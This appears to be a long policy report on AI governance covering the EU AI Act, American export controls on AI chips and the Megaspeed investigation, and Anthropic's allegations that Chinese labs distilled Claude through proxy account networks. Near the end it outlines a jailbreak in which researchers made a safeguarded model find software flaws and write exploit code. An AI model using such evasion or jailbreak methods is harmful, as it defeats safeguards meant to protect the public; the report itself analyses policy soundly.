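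Safety testing is a good candidate for the same effect. A developer that tests a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it in Europe has also tested it for every other market. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI matched its safety, security and transparency work to the Code shortly before enforcement began. However, OpenAI had its own framework for dangerous capabilities well before the Code existed, which weakens this as evidence of the Code's influence. Labels and warnings are easier to confine to Europe, since a company can show them only to users there.

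More surprising evidence comes from DeepSeek, which on 3 December 2026 published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk", a term used in the AI Act. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) lists DeepSeek's four main concerns as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. All four are also on the Commission's list of systemic risks, given in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times, 2026). DeepSeek also promised to test open models without the filters that protect its online service, which will benefit users far outside Europe if it keeps that promise.

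The overlap in wording may reflect the Act's influence, but there are other explanations. Actualno (2026) traces the policy to a change of attitude in China and to the September revision of TC260's safety framework, while DeepSeek attributed its limits to expert judgement and international discussion. Western companies' frameworks also cover much the same dangers. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of those models predate the Act's duties, so the figure is weak evidence of how companies are responding to it, but it shows how much Chinese practice had to change.

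Some American companies have responded to EU rules by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld versions of Llama that could process images, blaming unpredictable European regulation, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until April 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These cases show that developers can sometimes treat Europe as a separate market, and that Europeans are among those who lose out when they do. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June 2026, by contrast, resulted from an American order. Virkkunen responded by insisting that Europe was not a "security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

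Europe's dependence on American models makes the Commission's strongest threat, ordering a model off the European market, less believable. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes how the EU relies on negotiated access to American models to improve its cyber defences. Removing one of those models would hurt European companies and cyber defenders. A fine would do less damage to users, but it could provoke Washington. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" when the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

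An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the official reasons. American pressure may have contributed, but the delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for foreign developers.

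Zhang writes that the loss of Fable also pushed European companies towards Chinese open models. Siemens, the German engineering group, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software in partnership with Alibaba Cloud. Such a contract gives the Commission more influence than many free downloads would, because Siemens can ask Alibaba for the documents that the AI Act requires, and Alibaba could lose Siemens as a customer if it doesn't supply them.

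## American export controls on AI chips

The European Commission has power over a developer only if the developer wants European customers. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights may not need American customers, but it needs chips, and American companies design the best ones. The United States cannot tell such a laboratory how to test its models, so since 2022 it has tried to limit how much computing power the laboratory can use.

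Chips are easier to control than most other things an AI developer needs. Researchers can change countries, and anyone can copy a published algorithm. But training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a few factories can make them.

### How American law follows a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100, a widely used AI chip, in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Another company might build the chip into a server in Malaysia and sell the server through a reseller in Singapore. American export law can cover each of these sales even if the chip never enters the United States.

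The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to certain foreign-made goods if their makers used controlled American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can cover even a chip that a Chinese company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. A covered chip remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

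Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a version of the export controls, since repealed, that treated a data centre as a factory and a model's weights as its product. A model trained abroad on American chips could therefore itself have needed an American licence.

The rule works because foreign companies have something to lose. TSMC cannot easily replace its American equipment, so it has a strong reason to obey. A small reseller has much less reason to, because it can close and reopen under another name.

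### From October 2022 to the H200 reversal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued the first broad limits on AI chips for China in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and the H800, which had reduced exchange speeds. The H800 could do as many calculations a second as the H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

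BIS closed that gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the agency dropped the test of exchange speed, added one for performance density (computing power relative to chip size), and extended licensing to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties. The main measure of computing power is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

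Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's TPP but fast memory, which helps when a model is answering users.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate AI chip sales worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). Eighteen allies could buy freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial on license applications. Each remaining country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and could double it by making security commitments to Washington.

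The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it kept the older controls. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS warned at the same time that supplying chips to data centres that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, and that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export rules.

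Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the H100's computing power and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires the buyer to screen remote users.

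The H200 has between six and seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 but approved sales of the H200 eight months later, so it was not applying a fixed view of how much computing power is dangerous.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies can train AI models on chips they don't own by renting computing capacity overseas. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell complained to the Commerce Secretary about this in November, citing press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

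A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, largely ends that position for AI chips. BIS (2026) explained that companies should not be able to get round limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

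The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre gives or will give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing. A restricted company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore is a restricted company because its parent has its headquarters in China. The data centre must also count computing rented to a customer elsewhere if that customer trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to it.

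Exporters have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. A data centre that starts providing this much computing to a Chinese company after the chips are delivered also needs permission, even if it had no part in importing them. American cloud companies' foreign data centres are not exempt from this part of the rule.

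A separate provision now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their purpose. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in these countries, meaning the movement of exported goods to a forbidden user or use. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips and the parties involved. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates keeps favourable treatment, with a presumption of approval for most licences.

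| Example | Does the supplier or data centre need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys H100s for its own use | Yes |
| An American company buys H100s for its own use in Malaysia | No, if the supplier reports the sale |
| A German data centre rents 500 of its 2,000 H100s to Alibaba | No, because this is about 7.9 million TPP |
| The same data centre rents 900 H100s to Alibaba | Yes, because this is about 14.2 million TPP |
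| It rents those 900 only for recommending products to shoppers | Probably not, if the supplier files a report |

The last example depends on an exclusion for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. The exclusion would suit ByteDance and Alibaba, whose video and shopping apps depend on such systems. It does not cover systems that generate new text, images, video or software. The written limit is clear, but the same chips can both rank videos and train a language model, so someone has to check how they are used. Katten also found a contradiction, because the rule's introduction suggests that existing operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days anyway.

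All data centres that already provide restricted companies with more than the threshold have those 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, but it hasn't published the criteria. Legal 500 points out that the rule also leaves unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer. Operators without a licence may face "future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying more chips.

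A court might reject part of the rule. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly lets BIS require a licence to provide computing services, as opposed to shipping chips. BIS apparently thought it needed new powers over cloud computing, since it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. An operator in Malaysia would have to weigh a lawsuit against the risk of losing its chip supplier, so the rule may change behaviour even if part of it is unlawful.

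The new rule also fits poorly with the January one. A Chinese company can apply to buy thousands of H200s for a data centre in China, while a Malaysian operator needs a licence to rent it 800 of them. BIS reviews both applications case by case. Renting is arguably safer for the United States, because the operator can cut off a customer's access, while chips in China are hard to recover. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Trump went further than his own rule on 20 November, when he said his administration was not allowing data centres to go to other countries. He gave no details and said he hadn't briefed his officials.

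### What 12 million TPP can train

The limit of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, which have a TPP of 15,800 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

For 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they achieve 40% of their maximum, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a developer would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten years.

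Developers can train faster by using 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for much of V3's training. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a training run of 10^25 operations could take about half as long, even though the chip's TPP stays the same.

DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or two months on the company's 2,048 H800s. With 760 such chips it would have taken about five months. The threshold would therefore have delayed a model like V3 without preventing it, but would make a much larger model impractical. The threshold is well below the size of the projects that worry Washington. At roughly $40,000 per installed chip, 760 H100s would cost about $30 million. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* cites a New York Times report on A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with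 hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, mainly to serve a Chinese technology company.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked sites as those whose physical or digital connections let them operate as a single pool. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one training cluster between two buildings.

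However, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators that have 2,000 each. It would use about 11.1 million TPP at each site, just under the limit, but 111 million in total. An older control, as BIS now interprets it, applies when a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing. The company would avoid that control too, because it would use only 35% of each site.

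If the company connected the ten sites to train one model, they would probably count as linked. But it doesn't need to connect them for many other jobs, such as answering users, testing ideas for a new model or producing synthetic training data. Each operator can then truthfully report that it is below the threshold, and only the tenant knows the total. BIS could detect the pattern if it collected customer records from every operator and compared them, but the rule mainly requires exporters to obtain such records and hand them over when asked. BIS can also tell an individual company that it needs a licence, which would help once officials know which company to investigate.

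The law firms' summaries leave some doubt about whether the limit applies to Chinese tenants combined or separately. WilmerHale's wording suggests that a data centre must add up what all restricted companies use, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group. Two unrelated tenants with 500 H100s each would exceed the limit under the first reading but not under the second.

### Megaspeed and what an inspection can find

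Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known test of whether the United States can track where its chips go. It began in 2023 as the overseas business of a Chinese gaming company. United Daily News' *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, summarising reporting by the New York Times, says Megaspeed soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, later reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion.

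Investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get round the controls. It could have done so by sending them chips, which would have been illegal without a licence, or by renting them computing power in Malaysia or Indonesia, which was not necessarily illegal at the time.

The most serious allegation comes from an unnamed Indonesian official, who claims in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed bought probably went to Indonesia. According to the official, investigators believe much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. Indonesian police had searched the premises of Megaspeed's subsidiary earlier in the year at the FBI's request and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips.

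The empty racks show that the chips were not at that site when the police arrived, but they do not show that the chips were in China. The evidence that chips reached Indonesia is firmer. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) cites shipping records showing that the Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026.

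DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the outline of their investigation. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their statement. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Singapore's own investigation continues, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

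Outsiders could learn little from Nvidia's public statements. In October 2025, four months after it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia told the New York Times that it had found no evidence of chips going to China. That may have been true, but readers would not have guessed that the sales had stopped. Some imports seem to have continued after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, perhaps because other companies make and sell servers containing Nvidia's chips.

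BIS cannot search a foreign warehouse without the host government's cooperation, which it had in Singapore. Even then, an inspection only records what is there on the day. During an earlier visit to a Malaysian data centre run by a Megaspeed subsidiary, American officials found some chips still in their boxes. This made them suspicious but proved nothing, because chips may also be in boxes when a data centre is still being fitted out.

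The bureau is also short of staff. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, all but 54 after shipment. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number of these officers at 25, which would mean about 65 checks each a year, covering goods from machine tools to chips. BIS has asked Congress for more than 65 officers abroad and 290 more special agents. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

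The November rule makes inspectors' work harder in one respect. They can count the chips in a rack and read the serial numbers, but they can't tell from the hardware who is using it over the internet. To find out, they need contracts, payment records and usage logs, most of which the operator holds. The rule lets BIS put pressure on an exporter whose customer withholds this information, but an operator that wants to cheat can supply false records.

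### Smuggled chips and location checks

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They extrapolated from public evidence of smuggling and had to judge how much went unreported, so the range is more informative than the median. In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company records and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months.

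Even the low estimate is nearly five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. But smuggled chips are harder to gather into one large cluster, and their owners can't count on repairs or support from Nvidia.

American prosecutors have also charged 17 defendants in six other investigations, in connection with alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed. These cases show that the trade exists, but the number of cases prosecutors find depends on how hard they look.

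One proposal is to check where chips are by timing their replies to a trusted server. The server would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. A signal travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Singapore that quickly. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer without extracting the key.

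As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required some form of location check on exported advanced chips. Nvidia opposed compulsory tracking and "kill switches", arguing that they would create weaknesses hackers could exploit. China's internet regulator, the CAC, asked Nvidia that July whether its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely, and Nvidia denied that they contained any back door. A location check doesn't have to include a way to disable the chip, though. In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own optional location software.

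In the Megaspeed case, such checks would have given BIS a reason to investigate within days if thousands of chips sold to an Indonesian subsidiary had stopped responding or responded too slowly. They would not help when a Chinese company in Shenzhen rents computing power in Malaysia, because the chips really are in Malaysia. They also would not locate older chips that lack the necessary hardware or software. The same technique could help maintain a register of chips under an international agreement.

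### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Several Chinese developers have said that chips are their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power. Developers have some reason to exaggerate a foreign obstacle, but their behaviour supports the claim. Moonshot halted new K3 subscriptions, and the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

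In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers compiled by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15%. But the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total, and it sorted computers by location, so a cluster in Johor that a Chinese company rented would not count as Chinese. American companies also spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones, so there would be a gap even without the controls.

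The main evidence against a large effect is that Chinese models lag by only three to seven months after four years of controls. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them. Many of the chips used for those models, including the H800s used for V3, were also legal to buy or rent at the time. The controls had large gaps for most of the period, so the models of 2025 and 2026 are a poor test of what strict controls would do.

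Shortages also pushed Chinese engineers to get more from each chip, and DeepSeek published many of its methods, so developers everywhere can use them. These efficiency gains make any fixed limit on computing less restrictive each year. A threshold of 12 million TPP, for example, will allow a more capable model in 2028 than it does now.

The controls have probably hurt Chinese developers most in running experiments and serving users, which both require many chips at once. This is consistent with Chinese companies releasing strong models but struggling to meet demand for them.

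### Have they helped Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to its competitors. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50%. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but some evidence supports its argument. The H20 ban gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to find suppliers that Washington could not cut off. When the United States reversed the ban, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip. DeepSeek has moved its software towards Huawei's hardware, and each developer that does so helps improve the tools, which makes it easier for others to follow.

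China's chip policy is older than the American export controls. The government set up its main investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a national priority the following year. It would have supported Huawei even without the controls, though private customers might have been slower to buy Huawei's chips.

China also struggles to make enough good chips, and American and allied controls on chipmaking machines make this harder. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended those controls to more equipment made abroad. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. EconoTimes has reported that the United States approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China. The two figures cover different chips and periods, and approved chips may not have been delivered,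 but China clearly still wants more foreign chips than its own factories can replace.

Some of Huawei's supply came from TSMC. In 2024, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another Chinese customer matched a component in a Huawei AI processor, and it stopped the shipments. The November rule addresses such cases by giving factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip doesn't need a licence when its designer is based in China or one of the five newly controlled countries. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers may also face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

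So far, the controls seem to have increased demand for Chinese chips more than they have increased supply. That could change if Chinese factories solve their production problems. Nvidia would then find it hard to win back customers who had spent years rewriting their software for Chinese chips.

### Objections from Beijing and from allies

China rejects the controls in principle. EconoTimes reports that Beijing described the November rule as "economic coercion", and UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson calling the American actions over Megaspeed an abuse of export controls. Beijing's own draft export list weakens this objection, because it would also restrict Chinese AI technology on national security grounds. China's objection is stronger for companies with no military links. The American rule covers a Chinese maker of translation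 software simply because of where its headquarters are, and the US does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong.

Friendly governments have objected mainly to losing their own access to the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule put ten EU countries among the favoured allies and left out the other 17, including Poland. The European Commission protested in January 2025 that all EU members should be able to buy American chips freely, since these countries were an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers, also complained that the rule covered mainstream products and older chips, regardless of how customers would use them. The rule's defenders could reply that exempting a country would attract smugglers, who go wherever controls are weakest.

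The November rule resolves much of the European objection. A Polish data centre can buy unlimited chips for ordinary customers. The burden has moved to South-East Asia and Brazil, where local cloud companies need licences that their American competitors don't. Washington can punish an American parent company more easily, which is a reason for the distinction, but the rule still gives Microsoft or Amazon an advantage over a Malaysian company that has done nothing wrong.

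The rule also puts pressure on governments. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The controls depend on cooperation from the countries that have most reason to resent them. Malaysia's disclosure rules, for example, would help BIS because Malaysian officials can inspect a building in Johor, whereas American officials need permission.

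The new rule is looser than the AI Diffusion Rule for most customers in most of the world, even though its threshold is lower. The old rule limited what customers could buy, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an ordinary buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new threshold of 12 million TPP applies to what a data centre provides to companies from China and other restricted countries.

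### What the controls do for safety

BIS justifies the rule mainly by what a hostile state could do with more computing power. According to EconoTimes, BIS's examples are military programmes, cyber operations, weapons development and disinformation. These are reasons for keeping an American advantage, but they overlap with safety, because a model that helps a Chinese military unit hack can also help a criminal once its weights are public.

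The clearest safety benefit of the controls is delay. If a shortage of chips makes Chinese open-weight models arrive three months later, defenders get three more months to prepare. Attackers also need computing power, and far more of it to run thousands of AI agents than to run one. But criminals in most countries can still rent or buy enough chips for ordinary attacks, and the November rule isn't meant to stop them.

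Other effects of the controls are bad for safety. A laboratory short of chips has less computing power to test its models and search its logs for incidents. It also has more reason to publish its models' weights and let other companies host them. If it moves to Huawei's chips, American officials can no longer cut off its supply.

BIS could use licences to promote safety more directly by approving a data centre's application only if its Chinese tenant tests new models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders check the results. A developer that badly needed the computing power might accept, although Beijing might forbid it. The conditions in the January and November rules mostly concern who uses the chips, how many they use and for what purpose. None of the published terms requires a developer to test its models, so Chinese laboratories need the same licence whether they are careful or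 reckless, while a French laboratory can rent as many chips as it can afford even if it is reckless.

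## Keeping foreign users off American models

The November chip rule limits how much American hardware Chinese companies can rent. Keeping foreigners off American models is harder in one respect, because a chip has a serial number and a physical location, while a company offering a model online sees only a customer's account, payment method and apparent location, and the customer can fake all three.

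In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese developers had used Claude on a huge scale, although the company doesn't sell to China. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to keep two models away from foreigners, and Anthropic ended up switching them off for Americans too.

| | Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it | Anthropic, in its own terms | Commerce Department |
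| Whom it excluded | Customers in China, and Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Everyone except US citizens and permanent residents, wherever they were |
| What Anthropic had to find out | Where each customer was and who owned it | The nationality and immigration status of each user |
| Penalty for letting in the wrong person | None from the government | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Result | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts got in | Permitted users lost access too |

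The penalties largely explain the opposite results. Anthropic could tolerate some mistakes under its own policy, so it kept selling and looked for people evading the rules. Under the order, it could have broken federal law each time it missed a foreign user.

### The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, citing national security. Since September 2025 its ban has also covered companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by companies from China or another excluded country. Alibaba's office in Singapore, for example, can't become a customer.

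Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, alleged that the three laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the alleged total.

The laboratories allegedly used proxy services, which open accounts under many names and resell access to Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

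Anthropic noticed the campaigns because the requests were repetitive. A customer might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but customers don't normally send tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. It says it traced this data to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also says other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

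This is more detail than Anthropic gave when it blamed the Chinese state for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, but outsiders still can't check the logs. The evidence for who sent the requests also seems stronger than the evidence for why they were sent. Developers use rivals' models to write code and to compare their performance with that of their own models, and Anthropic did not publish a breakdown separating these uses from collecting training data.

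### How a model learns from another model's answers

A Chinese developer could use Claude to teach its own model to repair software without having Claude's weights. It could write 100,000 repair tasks, send them to Claude and record every step Claude takes. It would then run the repaired programs, discard the failures, and train its model to predict the successful transcripts word by word. The model would gradually become more likely to take similar steps on tasks it has never seen.

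A developer can also use Claude to grade its own model's answers. The model writes several answers to a question, Claude grades them against a list of criteria, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that was graded highly. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way, and that it also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek examples of reasoning as well as results.

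A developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers does not automatically copy Claude's safeguards. Claude's filters are separate programs on Anthropic's servers, so they are not copied with the answers. The new model would learn Claude's trained refusals only if the developer asked harmful questions and included the refusals in its training data. A developer that wants a better programming model has little reason to do that, yet skill at finding and repairing software flaws is also useful for attacking software.

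As Anthropic concludes, models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but their developers can add their own. CAISI found, for example, that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

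### How much Claude's answers helped

The best public evidence that distillation works comes from DeepSeek. Its January 2025 report on R1 describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error scored 47%.

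DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are modest compared with those 800,000 examples, though they could have helped with a particular skill. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained fewer useful examples than that total suggests, because a single task can take many exchanges. An agent may need 50 to repair a program. At that rate, 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks, before MiniMax threw out the failures.

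Anthropic says that the apparently rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. It gives no measurement to support this, such as a comparison between models trained with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports chip controls and competes with all three companies. Distillation probably saved them time and money, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether it saved them weeks or a year.

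Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because training an existing model on a few hundred thousand of another model's answers takes far less computing than building one from scratch. Distillation is therefore most attractive to developers that are short of chips.

### Denials, legality and the response in Washington

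*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published the day after the announcement, quoted no reply from the three companies. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper. It said R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model might have contained text those models wrote. DeepSeek's answer may well be true, but it concerns an older model and a different American company.

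Anthropic's terms forbid both access from China and the use of Claude's answers to train competing models, so its simplest legal claim would be for breach of contract. Copyright would help less, because text written entirely by a machine can't be copyrighted under American law. A court would also need jurisdiction over a company in Beijing or Shanghai that had signed up through a reseller under a false name. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit when Lichtenberg wrote.

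Critics found the complaint hypocritical. Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books for training. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral case more than its security case, since a model trained on Claude's answers is just as useful to a hacker regardless of Anthropic's own conduct.

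OpenAI made the same accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to the House committee on China in February 2026. The committee had concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used such methods. Anthropic responded by building software that detects suspicious patterns, sharing technical traces with other companies and the authorities, and tightening checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which the proxy networks had exploited most. These steps make distillation harder, but a proxy network can still hide its requests among those of real customers.

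### The jailbreak that led to the June order

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump chose a voluntary approach. In an executive order on 2 June, he invited developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. He also directed federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber abilities by a deadline in August.

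Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before that process existed. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

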